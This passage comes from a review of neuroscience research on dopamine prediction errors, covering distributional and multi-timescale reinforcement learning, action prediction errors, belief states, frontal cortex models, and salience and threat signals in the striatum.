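The theory also predicts how a neuron's reversal point relates to its responses on either side of that point. Neurons whose firing rises steeply for better-than-predicted rewards and falls gently for worse ones should have high reversal points. Dabney and colleagues found this relationship, then treated the reversal points and slopes as expectiles and calculated which distribution of rewards would produce them. The calculated distribution reproduced several peaks of the true one, but the same calculation on simulated classical neurons did not.

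Day-to-day changes in how much the mice expected do not seem to explain the differences between neurons, even though most of the neurons came from different recording sessions. A neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and neurons recorded together in one mouse also had different reversal points.

A rival account from sensory neuroscience is harder to rule out. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (2024), Schütt, Kim and Ma argue that neurons with a limited range of firing rates transmit more information about reward if their thresholds are spread across the likely amounts. This spread could produce varied reversal points even if the rest of the brain never used them to represent risk. The learning rule that sets the thresholds in their model closely resembles distributional learning, so the two accounts are hard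 to tell apart using dopamine recordings alone.

### Risk in the striatum

A better test is whether the striatum learns about risk. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, taught mice that two odours led to no water, two led to 4 microlitres, and two led to either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The mice licked equally for the safe and risky odours, so a difference in brain activity between those odours was unlikely to reflect movement or preference.

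The researchers recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. Activity across the population was more similar for two odours with the same risk than for a safe and a risky odour. A decoder trained to separate one safe odour from one risky odour could also separate the other safe odour from the other risky one better than chance. The information about risk was in the pattern across neurons, since fewer individual neurons tracked risk than the researchers expected from odour responses alone.

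Lowet and colleagues used a toxin to destroy dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice before training. On that side, information about risk became weaker, but information about average reward remained. This fits distributional learning but is harder to reconcile with the classic account, which holds that the brain uses dopamine to learn the average. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived or that the other side of the brain may have supplied the average. They also consider the more radical possibility that learning the average does not require dopamine.

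In their model, D1 and D2 neurons represent different parts of the distribution. D1 neurons learn more from positive errors and become optimistic, while D2 neurons learn more from negative errors and become pessimistic. With the 3-to-1 weighting from the earlier example, the D1 prediction for the risky odour settles at 5 and the D2 prediction at 3. Both settle at 4 for the safe odour. The difference in response from an odour that predicts no reward should therefore be larger for the risky odour than for the safe one in D1 neurons, and smaller in D2 neurons. Imaging of about 1,000 neurons of each type showed this pattern. Switching the neurons on or off also changed the mice's licking roughly as the model predicted, although a closely related model fitted the licking about as well.

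These results support distributional learning, but they do not require dopamine neurons to carry different errors. In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) simulate a version in which D1 and D2 neurons receive the same error but learn from it at different rates. Risk makes their values diverge, and a slow decay of the values limits the divergence. Outside the striatum, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that predictions also vary across single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex. Those neurons also differed in how quickly they learned from positive and negative errors, which is more direct evidence for the proposed learning process.

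### Different time horizons

Dopamine neurons may also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice with four odours that signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They estimated a discount factor for each of 50 dopamine neurons from how its response to the odour changed with the delay. Two example neurons had discount factors of 0.72 and 0.34 per second.

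A learner with only the first neuron could not distinguish a small reward soon from a larger one later. At a discount factor of 0.72, a reward of 1 after 0.6 seconds has a value of 0.82, and so does a reward of 2.8 after 3.75 seconds. At a discount factor of 0.34, the two values are 0.52 and 0.05. A learner with both neurons could therefore work out the reward's size and delay. Masset and colleagues decoded the expected delay from the neurons' responses better than with a model in which every neuron had the same discount factor.

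They also found that a neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in a second task. Measurement noise could produce variety within one task but would not carry over to another, so the correlation is stronger evidence that the neurons discount differently.

Many discount factors could also explain why people and animals usually discount hyperbolically, with value falling by a larger proportion each second at first than it does later. Standard TD learning discounts exponentially, so value falls by the same proportion each second. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) showed that many exponential discounters together can produce hyperbolic discounting. The average value of the two example neurons falls by 47 per cent in the first second but by only 29 per cent between the fifth and sixth,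 because by then nearly all the remaining value comes from the neuron that discounts more slowly.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. In their model, which Sousa (2024) calls time-magnitude reinforcement learning, a population of neurons learns which combinations of reward size and delay are likely. The code also adapts to the delays the animal has experienced.

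The evidence for that adaptation is mixed. The researchers recorded 43 light-identified neurons in six animals, with delays of up to six seconds. When they removed the longest delay, the discount factors fell, as predicted, though the statistical support was modest. Removing the shortest delay should have raised them, but there was no clear rise. Five neurons had estimated discount factors above 1, which would mean that reward gains value with delay. Sousa and colleagues suspect a limitation of the measurement, since three of those neurons came from sessions without an immediate reward for comparison. Adaptation need not conflict with the stable differences that Masset and colleagues found, because the neurons' discount factors could all shift while keeping the same order.

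The time horizon also depends on where dopamine arrives. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that in rats, future rewards lost value slowly in the ventral striatum, faster in the dorsomedial striatum and fastest in the dorsolateral striatum. The influence of past rewards also became briefer in that order. An animal might need the shorter horizons to learn rapid sequences of movement and the longer ones to learn to forage. In Campbell and colleagues' account, a circuit could set the discount factor through the balance between the rise and fall in dopamine activity after D1 neurons fire.

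### Errors about separate features

The recordings so far came from simple tasks, in which a mouse waited for water. Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) used a harder task in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*. Mice ran through a virtual maze with towers on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more towers. The researchers imaged more than 300 dopamine neurons. Different groups of neurons responded to the mouse's position, its movements or the towers, and neurons close together tended to belong to the same group. Responses to reward were much more widespread.

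Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024), in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, explain this by dividing the TD error into parts. Suppose that the value of a state is a sum of contributions from separate features, such as the mouse's position and the number of towers on the left. The change in value is then also a sum, with one part for each feature:

δᵢ = share of reward + γ × (feature i's contribution next) − (feature i's contribution now)

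Each dopamine neuron carries the part of the error that comes from one or a few features, and these parts add up to the ordinary TD error. If a tower on the left raises one feature's contribution to the predicted value from 0.2 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, only the neurons for that feature respond. Every neuron receives a share of the reward, so reward excites nearly all of them.

The model explains how neurons could respond to different events and still jointly calculate one error. But the striatum must add up their parts of the error to learn correctly. In a blocking experiment, a light is added after a noise already predicts the outcome. A connection that received only the light's part of the error would strengthen anyway. Dopamine from different neurons could mix where their axons overlap, but how completely it mixes is an open question.

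*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides value by type of reward instead. Its learner stores one value for food and another for water, then weights them by its current needs. An animal that becomes thirsty can therefore change its preferences without relearning anything. The model predicts that some dopamine neurons will carry errors for one type of reward more than another, which differs from signalling an error about a reward's identity.

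### Movement and genetic subtypes

Some dopamine neurons respond to movement without any reward. These responses are especially prominent at the outer edge of the SNc. Researchers first suggested that they trigger or invigorate movement. When researchers more recently stimulated SNc neurons at strengths that mimicked natural dopamine release, mice did not start moving or move faster, but they did repeat what they had been doing.

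Gene expression helps distinguish these neurons from those that signal reward. In *Unique functional responses differentially map onto genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons*, Azcorra, Gaertner and colleagues (2023) compared three subtypes in the SNc. Neurons expressing *Anxa1* were active when mice accelerated and barely responded to rewards. The *Calb1* and *Vglut2* subtypes had different response patterns. These differences make it unlikely that all the variety comes from one error with different amounts of noise. But they don't show that the movement signal is an error, because activity that only accompanied acceleration would look the same.

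### Action prediction error

The strongest evidence that some movement-related dopamine is an error comes from Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action:

action prediction error = 1 − predicted probability of the action taken

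If a mouse has turned left after a certain sound on half of the trials, its next left turn after that sound produces an error of 0.5. Once it turns left on 90 per cent of trials, the error is 0.1. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the action. Reward does not appear in the equation, so the researchers call the signal value-free.

In their task, a mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a rapid burst of overlapping tones. Water was available at one side port if most of the tones were low, and at the other if most were high. The researchers measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and fell without it. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Tail dopamine did not respond to the sounds alone or to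 an unexpectedly large or small reward.

The absence of a reward response in the tail of the striatum depends partly on which mice the researchers counted. They excluded eight mice whose recordings showed reward responses, because other laboratories had not seen such responses in the tail. They later examined the brains of six of these mice and found that the fibre had missed the tail in all six. This makes the exclusions reasonable, although they did not check the other two mice.

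Three results suggest that the movement signal was an error signal. It shrank as mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. And when white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal for the same movement grew again. Models based on movement alone, novelty or salience did not match the full set of results.

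The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice poked into the central port, but only on trials with one of the two sounds. Over the session, the mice became biased towards the choice paired with stimulation. The stimulation did not change the choice on the trial when it happened, so it seemed to act through learning. Stimulation when the mice reached the side port did not produce this bias. Mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received stimulation, which suggests that they did not find the stimulation rewarding or unpleasant. Natural dopamine signals had a similar effect on choices. After a larger signal, mice were more likely to repeat the choice, and their next path was more similar to the previous one.

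Destroying the tail's dopamine inputs before training slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached, but it did not slow their movements. Switching off the tail's D1 or D2 neurons had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice chose correctly on more than about 65 per cent of trials.

A computer model shows why action prediction errors alone cannot teach an animal which choice is rewarded. A beginner that chooses at random turns left half the time after each sound, so both actions become equally well predicted and the value-free system reinforces neither over the other. If reward learning first raises the correct choice to 70 per cent, the value-free system begins to predict that choice more strongly and makes it more likely still. In the model, the two systems together learned faster than reward learning alone. With the added assumption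 that the reward system's action preferences fade once its errors are small, control gradually passed to the value-free system.

This could stabilise a habit, because a few missed rewards would not directly weaken a well-practised action. In monkeys, associations in the matching part of the striatum have lasted more than 100 days without reward. But the system would also preserve a bad choice that the animal made often enough. So far, the link to habit rests mainly on the model, since Greenstreet and colleagues did not test whether trained mice would keep making the choice after the water lost its value.

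They suggest that all movement-related dopamine in the striatum may be action prediction error, which goes well beyond their evidence from one region and one task. They also saw responses to threat in the tail of the striatum, so dopamine carries other signals even there. Separate subtypes of dopamine neuron may carry these signals, with *Anxa1* neurons signalling action errors and *Vglut2* neurons signalling threat.

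### How closely the models fit

Many of these models predict whether a response will grow or shrink but not by how much. In the tail of the striatum, for example, a statistical model with separate terms for cues, choices and outcomes explained a median of only 5.5 per cent of the variation in the dopamine signal across a session, compared with 31.3 per cent in the ventral striatum. The action-error theory may therefore be right about the changes it predicts but leave most of the signal's variation unexplained.

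If each neuron can have its own learning rates, discount factor or feature, modellers also have more ways to fit the data after the fact, which strengthens Namboodiri's objection that TD models are too flexible. The best reply is to measure a neuron's properties in one task and use them to predict its behaviour in another, as Masset and colleagues did for discount factors. Dabney and colleagues propose similar tests for distributional learning. Neurons should stay in the same order from pessimistic to optimistic when the available rewards change, and stimulating only the optimistic ones should change how an animal responds to risk.

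## Errors about a model of the world, and the role of frontal cortex

TD learning takes its states as given, but animals often have to infer their state from incomplete evidence. Two seconds after an odour, for example, a mouse may be about to get water or may be in one of the few trials without any. It cannot sense which, but it can make a good guess if it knows how the task works. Many researchers now think that dopamine errors draw on this kind of knowledge, which amounts to a model of the world. Some argue that dopamine also helps to build the model, by signalling errors in predicting events that have no value.

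### Belief states

A belief state is a set of probabilities, one for each state the animal might be in. The animal's prediction is the average value of those states, weighted by their probabilities. If a mouse is 80 per cent sure that it is in a state worth 1, and the only alternative is a state worth 0, it predicts 0.8. A reward of 1 then produces a prediction error of 0.2.

Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, compared two tasks that differed only in how certain the reward was. Water followed an odour on every trial in one task and on 90 per cent of trials in the other, after a delay that varied in both. As the delay grew longer, the dopamine response to water shrank in the task where water was certain but grew in the task where it was not.

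Belief states explain both trends. If water is certain, a mouse that is still waiting knows that the water must be getting closer. Its prediction rises because nearer rewards count for more, so the water causes a smaller error. If water is uncertain, a long wait also suggests that none is coming. Let S be the share of rewards that normally arrive later than the present moment. Then

chance that water is still coming = 0.9S / (0.9S + 0.1)

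The chance that water will come is 90 per cent when the odour appears. If no water has come, the chance falls to 82 per cent by the time half of the rewards would normally have arrived, and to 47 per cent by the time nine-tenths would have, so water is more surprising when it comes late.

Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, found the same opposite trends with delays of 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. They also checked whether mice were just bad at timing long delays. In the uncertain task, any water that followed a different odour always came after 2.8 seconds. Dopamine neurons responded less to that water than to water that came 2.8 seconds after the variable-delay odour, so poor timing alone cannot explain the rise.

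However, the opposite trends do not prove that the mice were inferring anything. A learner that stored a separate value for each moment of waiting without water would eventually learn the same predictions from experience. Errors that change before the animal has had the experience needed to update a stored value are better evidence of inference.

In a 2010 study by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. After a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other target the next time it appeared. The change was smaller than after direct experience with that target, but a simple store of past rewards would not have produced it.

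Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, gave 11 mice blocks of five trials in which the same odour led to either a small or a big reward. In occasional blocks, the reward was intermediate throughout. Suppose the usual rewards are 1 and 10. A mouse that gets 4 will probably infer that it is in a small-reward block, so another 4 on the next trial is 3 better than expected. A mouse that gets 7 will probably infer a big-reward block, so another 7 is 3 worse than expected. The larger reward therefore produces the lower error. The dopamine responses followed this pattern and did not always increase with reward size.

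Similar results come from tasks in which mice choose between two options whose chances of reward switch without warning. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), models that updated beliefs about the hidden state matched dopamine release better than models that did not. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) reports that dopamine prediction error signals for one option also depended on past outcomes of the other, as expected if the outcomes of both options reveal the same hidden state.

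All of these findings still fit the RPE account. The animal uses a model to work out its state, and dopamine then signals an ordinary error in predicted value.

### A change of flavour

In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found that dopamine neurons responded when the flavour of rats' milk was switched between chocolate and vanilla, which the rats liked equally. Dopamine should not respond to such a switch if it signals only value. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019) describes a similar experiment with grape and tropical punch drinks. The pattern of activity across a group of neurons carried information about which flavour was surprising, although no single dopamine burst can specify this.

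Howard and Kahnt (2018), in *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, found a related response in people. They used fMRI to scan volunteers who expected one food odour and received another of equal value. The midbrain responded to the swap, and its responses to errors in identity and in value were correlated. The size of the midbrain response was also related to how much the representation of the expected odour changed in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes.

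A theory in which dopamine neurons carry only value errors can explain these results if different neurons carry errors for different rewards, as in Millidge and colleagues' model. When vanilla replaces chocolate, the error is negative in neurons for chocolate and positive in neurons for vanilla. The two errors cancel, but dopamine neurons can raise their firing rate more than they can lower it, so average firing could still rise.

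In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) argue that the dopamine signal is much richer than a value error. They point out that far more studies have tested how well dopamine tracks value than have challenged the assumption that it plays no part in learning about value-neutral features.

### Links between neutral cues

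Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, removed reward altogether from the first stage of their experiment. Their procedure, sensory preconditioning, has three stages:

- Rats experience neutral cue A followed by neutral cue B, and C followed by D, with no reward.
- B then comes to predict food, while D predicts nothing.
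- The rats encounter A and C again. If they learned the first links, they should expect food after A but not after C.

The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats. In the first stage, all four cues initially raised dopamine. The responses shrank with repetition, which fading novelty alone could explain. But the responses to B and D, which always followed another cue, shrank faster and further than the responses to A and C. When B later came to predict food, dopamine at the same sites showed the usual RPE pattern, although more weakly in the dorsomedial striatum.

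The researchers tested two further groups to find out what the rats had learned. With five rats, they reversed the order of the cues after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D, which no longer followed another cue, returned at once. With six other rats, they exchanged the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response to the second cue rose again, even though the cue was familiar and the rats had reason to expect a second cue of some kind.

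A value-only theory might still explain these results if novel cues are rewarding in themselves, or if the rats had learned beforehand that sounds often lead to food. Costa and colleagues answer that animals will not work for cues trained this way. They add that if the cues were valuable, the responses to A and C should have grown with training, but they shrank. This second argument is not decisive, because the value of novelty would fade as the cues became familiar.

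The response to the exchange of B and D is harder to explain by value. The two cues were equally familiar and neither had ever led to food, so replacing one with the other should produce no value error. But this result was statistically the weakest. It came from six rats and one surprising trial, and the follow-up comparison was only just significant. The response also built up over one to three seconds instead of peaking quickly, and the researchers chose a measurement window to suit it. The new pairing may simply have caught the rats' attention, but even then some part of the brain must have predicted which cue would come.

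Value-only theories do better at explaining the final stage, in which A makes rats expect food. Gershman (2017) proposed a learner that tracks how uncertain it is about each value. Such a learner can represent that the values of A and B are likely to rise and fall together, so when B gains value, A gains some too. This explains how value could spread from B to A, but not why dopamine should respond when one worthless cue is exchanged for another.

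The recordings show only that dopamine accompanied this learning. Optogenetic experiments that changed what rats learned about neutral cues suggest that it also contributes.

### What frontal cortex contributes

If dopamine errors depend on a model of the task, some part of the brain must supply that model. Starkweather and colleagues temporarily silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, while they recorded dopamine neurons. The response to water no longer grew with longer waits in the task where water was uncertain, but it still shrank with longer waits in the task where water was certain. Both tasks require timing, so the neurons had apparently kept information about elapsed time but lost information about whether water was still coming. Some prediction remained, because expected water produced only about 55 per cent of the response to unexpected water.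 The mice's licking did not change, so other brain areas must have supplied enough information to guide it.

Researchers disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex contributes. One view is that it represents economic value, which lets an animal compare different goods. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad described monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of the first juice or three of the second, a drop of the first is worth three of the second. Some orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, and others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. Their firing did not depend on where the juices appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

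In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex is instead a map of the states of a task, especially those the animal cannot directly observe. Their proposal explains why animals with orbitofrontal damage are slow to adjust when two options swap values. A healthy animal can treat the periods before and after the swap as different states, each with its own stored values, whereas an animal without the map has to unlearn the old values at each swap.

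Costa and colleagues inactivated the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in eight rats after training. The rats still responded more to B, which had directly preceded food, than to D. But they no longer responded more to A than to C, a preference that required combining two separate memories. If this region stored all learned values, inactivating it should have affected both comparisons, so the result favours the map. Inactivation also reduced the dopamine response to A in the nucleus accumbens. However, in rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex, dopamine responses to A and C were similar, even though the rats behaved differently towards them. Earlier recordings from dopamine neurons had found different responses to A and C.

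The orbitofrontal cortex can hold information about both an animal's state and what that state is worth, since the animal needs both. It does not seem to calculate the prediction error itself. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors* (2018) compared 347 reward-responsive orbitofrontal neurons with dopamine neurons from rats doing the same task. The orbitofrontal neurons carried the reward predictions needed to calculate a dopamine prediction error.

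To choose between a snack and money, a person also has to value different rewards on one scale. The best evidence for such a scale comes from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobe. In 2011 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher scanned hungry and thirsty volunteers as they made risky choices for money, food and water. Activity in both the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value of money and food, but the two fit a single scale suitable for choice only in the ventromedial region. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah provided causal evidence in 2007, when they found that people with damage to this region were less consistent in simple preferences, for instance choosing one food over a second, the second over a third, and then the third over the first. Both methods are too coarse to show whether the same neurons represent every kind of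 reward.

### The two-step task

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that tests whether people use a model when they choose. Each trial begins with a choice between two options, here called left and right. Left usually leads to a red room and occasionally to a blue one, and right does the reverse. Each room then gives a reward with a probability that slowly changes.

The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose that a person chooses left, unexpectedly ends up in the blue room and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left led to a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose right, because right is the better way to reach the blue room. If the usual transition has a 70 per cent chance, and the person now values the blue room at 0.8 and the red room at 0.4, then

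value of left = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

value of right = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68

Daw and colleagues found that people's choices mixed model-free and model-based strategies. The fMRI signal for prediction errors in the ventral striatum also reflected both, though they had expected that it might follow only the model-free calculation. This is hard to reconcile with a strict division between a model-free dopamine system and a model-based frontal cortex.

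### A network that learns how to learn

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang et al., 2018) offers an explanation that keeps the classic RPE. It treats the prefrontal cortex and connected parts of the striatum and thalamus as a recurrent neural network, whose units feed activity back to one another and so can hold information about recent events. In this theory, dopamine errors slowly change the strength of the network's connections over many related tasks. The trained network then learns each new task quickly through changes in its activity, without further changes to its connections. Wang et al. call this meta-reinforcement learning.

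In their simulation of the two-step task, a network of 48 units received its current observation, last action and last reward at each moment, and produced an action and an estimate of value. A model-free algorithm used TD errors to adjust the connections over many episodes. Because the better room kept changing, no fixed preference for left or right would work for long. The algorithm therefore strengthened connections that let the network use its recent choices, transitions and rewards to decide what to do next.

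The researchers then froze the connections and tested the network. After a rare transition led to a reward, it tended to switch to the other option, as a model-based learner would. The prediction errors of a model-based algorithm explained 89 per cent of the variation in the network's own, while those of a model-free algorithm explained almost none. Training with a model-free signal had therefore produced a network that behaved as if it had a model.

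In other simulations, the network adjusted its learning rate to how quickly the chances of reward were changing, and reproduced the prediction errors based on inferred value that Bromberg-Martin's group had found in monkeys. These learning rates were thousands of times higher than the one used to train its connections.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the theory's distinction between slow and fast learning in mice. The mice chose between two water spouts whose chances of reward changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, they became better at using recent rewards to choose. In five mice, the researchers used light to block an enzyme needed to strengthen connections in the orbitofrontal cortex. These mice improved more slowly than five controls. In expert mice, the same treatment did not impair learning from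 one trial to the next, but silencing the orbitofrontal cortex did. Slow learning therefore depended on changes in orbitofrontal connections, while fast learning depended on orbitofrontal activity, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not test whether dopamine drives the slow changes, which is an essential part of the theory.

People also seem to adjust their learning rates on two time scales. Simoens and Verguts (2026), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, report that volunteers in a fishing game quickly lowered their learning rates within each block and slowly learned which rate suited each location. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected the slowly learned rates.

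In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that similar error signals can accompany very different behaviour. In their task, a single missing reward revealed that two options had swapped. People switched after 96 per cent of unrewarded choices, but macaques after only 71 per cent. Both species had RPE signals in similar brain regions, but activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributed about seven times as much to predicting the next choice in people as in macaques. The comparison between species is tentative because the study included only three macaques, but it suggests that flexible behaviour depends on both the error and how the frontal cortex uses it.

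The theory of Wang and colleagues has several weaknesses. Their network needed far more practice than a laboratory animal gets. For the simulation with changing learning rates, they trained it on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials each, or eight million trials in total. An animal's earlier life might supply some of that experience, but nobody knows how much. In a simulation of monkeys that learned to solve new puzzles in a single trial, only 14 of 50 networks reached the best performance. The training method, backpropagation, is also unlikely to match how brain connections change.

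The simulated errors in the two-step task were almost purely model-based, whereas Daw's volunteers showed a mixture, so the theory needs something more to explain the model-free part. In one version of the theory, dopamine also carries information about recent rewards to the network during fast learning. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) reports that rewards can change choices without dopamine, which counts against that version. In the main version, the network could get the same information from the taste of the reward. But in both versions dopamine signals only reward errors, so neither explains why dopamine would respond when one worthless cue replaces another.

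## Dopamine as a signal of salience, novelty and information

A cue with no reward value may excite dopamine neurons simply because it catches the animal's attention. Several groups have built theories on this idea, in which dopamine signals that an event is important but not whether it is good or bad.

These theories rest on three related concepts. Salience is how strongly an event stands out. It can be physical, as with a loud noise, or motivational, when the event matters to the animal whether it is good or bad. (Incentive salience, the pull that makes a reward or its cue wanted, is a different concept.) Novelty is how unfamiliar an event is. Surprise is how far an event departs from the animal's prediction in either direction.

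The table shows how dopamine should respond if it signals each of these. The predictions are for an animal that has had the reward and the shock before but did not expect them at that moment.

| Event | RPE | Salience | Novelty | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | Rise | Rise | No change | Rise |
| Unexpected shock | Fall | Rise | No change | Rise |
| Omitted reward | Fall | No fall | No change | Rise |
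| New neutral sound | No change | Rise if loud | Rise | Rise |

### Neurons excited by unpleasant cues

In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) compared responses to cues for juice and cues for an unpleasant puff of air to the face. Two monkeys learned three cues for each outcome, which signalled a 100, 50 or 0 per cent chance of receiving it. Of 103 neurons, 24 fired less when the monkey saw the 100 per cent cue for the puff, as a value signal should. But 38 fired more, and as a group these neurons also responded strongly to the 100 per cent cue for juice. Their average response shrank as either outcome became less likely, so they were not just reacting to a cue appearing on the screen.

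The neurons excited by the puff cue tended to be in the upper, outer part of the SNc, while those inhibited by it were lower and nearer the midline, some in the VTA. The excited neurons' response to a cue was related to how quickly the monkey looked at it, so Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggested that these neurons signal motivational salience.

The puff itself, when unexpected, inhibited 47 neurons and excited only 11, and those 11 did not respond when an expected puff or drink failed to arrive. Matsumoto and Hikosaka warned that salience might not explain how these neurons respond to outcomes. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka later proposed, in the review *Dopamine in motivational control* (2010), that several types of dopamine neuron belong to separate brain networks and play different roles in motivation.

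### Novelty and threat in the tail of the striatum

Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that when mice first smelled a new odour, dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum responded strongly, but those in the ventral striatum did not respond. The response in the tail faded within about 30 presentations if nothing followed the odour, but it faded much less if the odour predicted an air puff.

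Dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum responded little to water once researchers masked the sound of its arrival. Their larger response in earlier experiments, when the mice could hear the water, had seemed to fit motivational salience. *Multiple Dopamine Systems* (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019) reports that these axons respond to air puffs and loud sounds but not to a bitter taste or a missing reward. They therefore seem to signal external threats rather than everything important or everything bad.

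Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, tested what dopamine does in the tail of the striatum. Mice chose between two ports that both gave water. When choosing one port also triggered stimulation of dopamine axons in the tail, the mice began to avoid that port, whereas stimulation in the ventral striatum made them prefer it. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail, mice no longer avoided a port that came with an air puff, but they still avoided one that gave a bitter taste or less water.

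The damage also changed how mice treated a new object. Healthy mice approached it briefly and retreated, often for more than 10 minutes. Mice with the damage began the same way but soon stayed near the object for longer. This suggests that dopamine in the tail of the striatum reinforces avoidance of a threat but is not needed for the initial retreat.

Watabe-Uchida and Uchida call the signal a threat prediction error because a predicted puff causes a smaller response than an unexpected one. However, a TD error would dip when a predicted puff fails to arrive, and this signal does not. They suggest that the lack of a dip is useful because an animal that quickly unlearned a danger might not survive its next encounter. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

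In a more natural test, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues made thirsty mice leave a shelter to get water (*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, 2025). A "monster", an unfamiliar object at the far end of the arena, charged back and forth with a loud noise whenever a mouse came too near. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged, and rose more for a big monster than for a small one. Mice with larger dopamine responses avoided the monster more often (correlation of 0.69 across 19 mice). In the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, dopamine responded mainly to the water. Within the tail, D1 neurons promoted avoidance, while D2 neurons helped the mice overcome the threat and reach the water.

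This account is hard to reconcile with a result from Greenstreet and colleagues, who found action prediction errors in the same region. They reported that mice did not avoid a place where they received dopamine stimulation in the tail. The two research teams may have activated different mixes of neurons.

### Perceived salience in the nucleus accumbens

A threat signal in the tail of the striatum does not contradict the RPE account in the ventral striatum, where the evidence for it is strongest. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency* that the account fails there too. When their mice worked for sugar water, dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens followed the RPE pattern. But foot shocks also raised dopamine, and stronger shocks raised it more, as did larger amounts of quinine, which is bitter. When the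 researchers repeated the same shock, the response shrank. They concluded that dopamine signals perceived salience, which depends on an event's physical intensity and its novelty to the animal.

They also tested whether dopamine might signal surprise. After mice had learned that a tone led to a shock, the researchers left out the shock on 20 per cent of trials. If a shock counts as 1 and the mouse expects 0.8, the shock is a surprise of 0.2 and its absence a surprise of 0.8. Dopamine rose in both cases, but it rose less when the shock was missing, whereas a surprise signal would have risen more. RPE does not fit either, because under RPE a shock and its absence should move dopamine in opposite directions. The results could still be reconciled with RPE if the rise at the missing shock reflected relief and the rise at the shock was a separate reaction to its intensity.

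The same laboratory then studied latent inhibition, in which an animal learns slowly about a cue that it has met many times without consequence. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain this. While nothing follows the cue, the predicted and actual outcomes are both zero, so there is no error and the cue's strength stays at zero. The rule therefore predicts that when the shocks begin, the animal will learn about the familiar cue as quickly as about a new one.

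Kutlu, Zachry and Melugin (2022) played white noise to five mice. The noise raised dopamine in the accumbens core, but the response faded with repetition. They then exposed other mice to a tone or light 33 times a session for four sessions, before pairing both this familiar cue and a new one with shock. The mice learned to fear the new cue faster, and only the new cue raised dopamine above baseline. Both differences disappeared when the researchers gave the shocks in a different setting from the earlier exposures.

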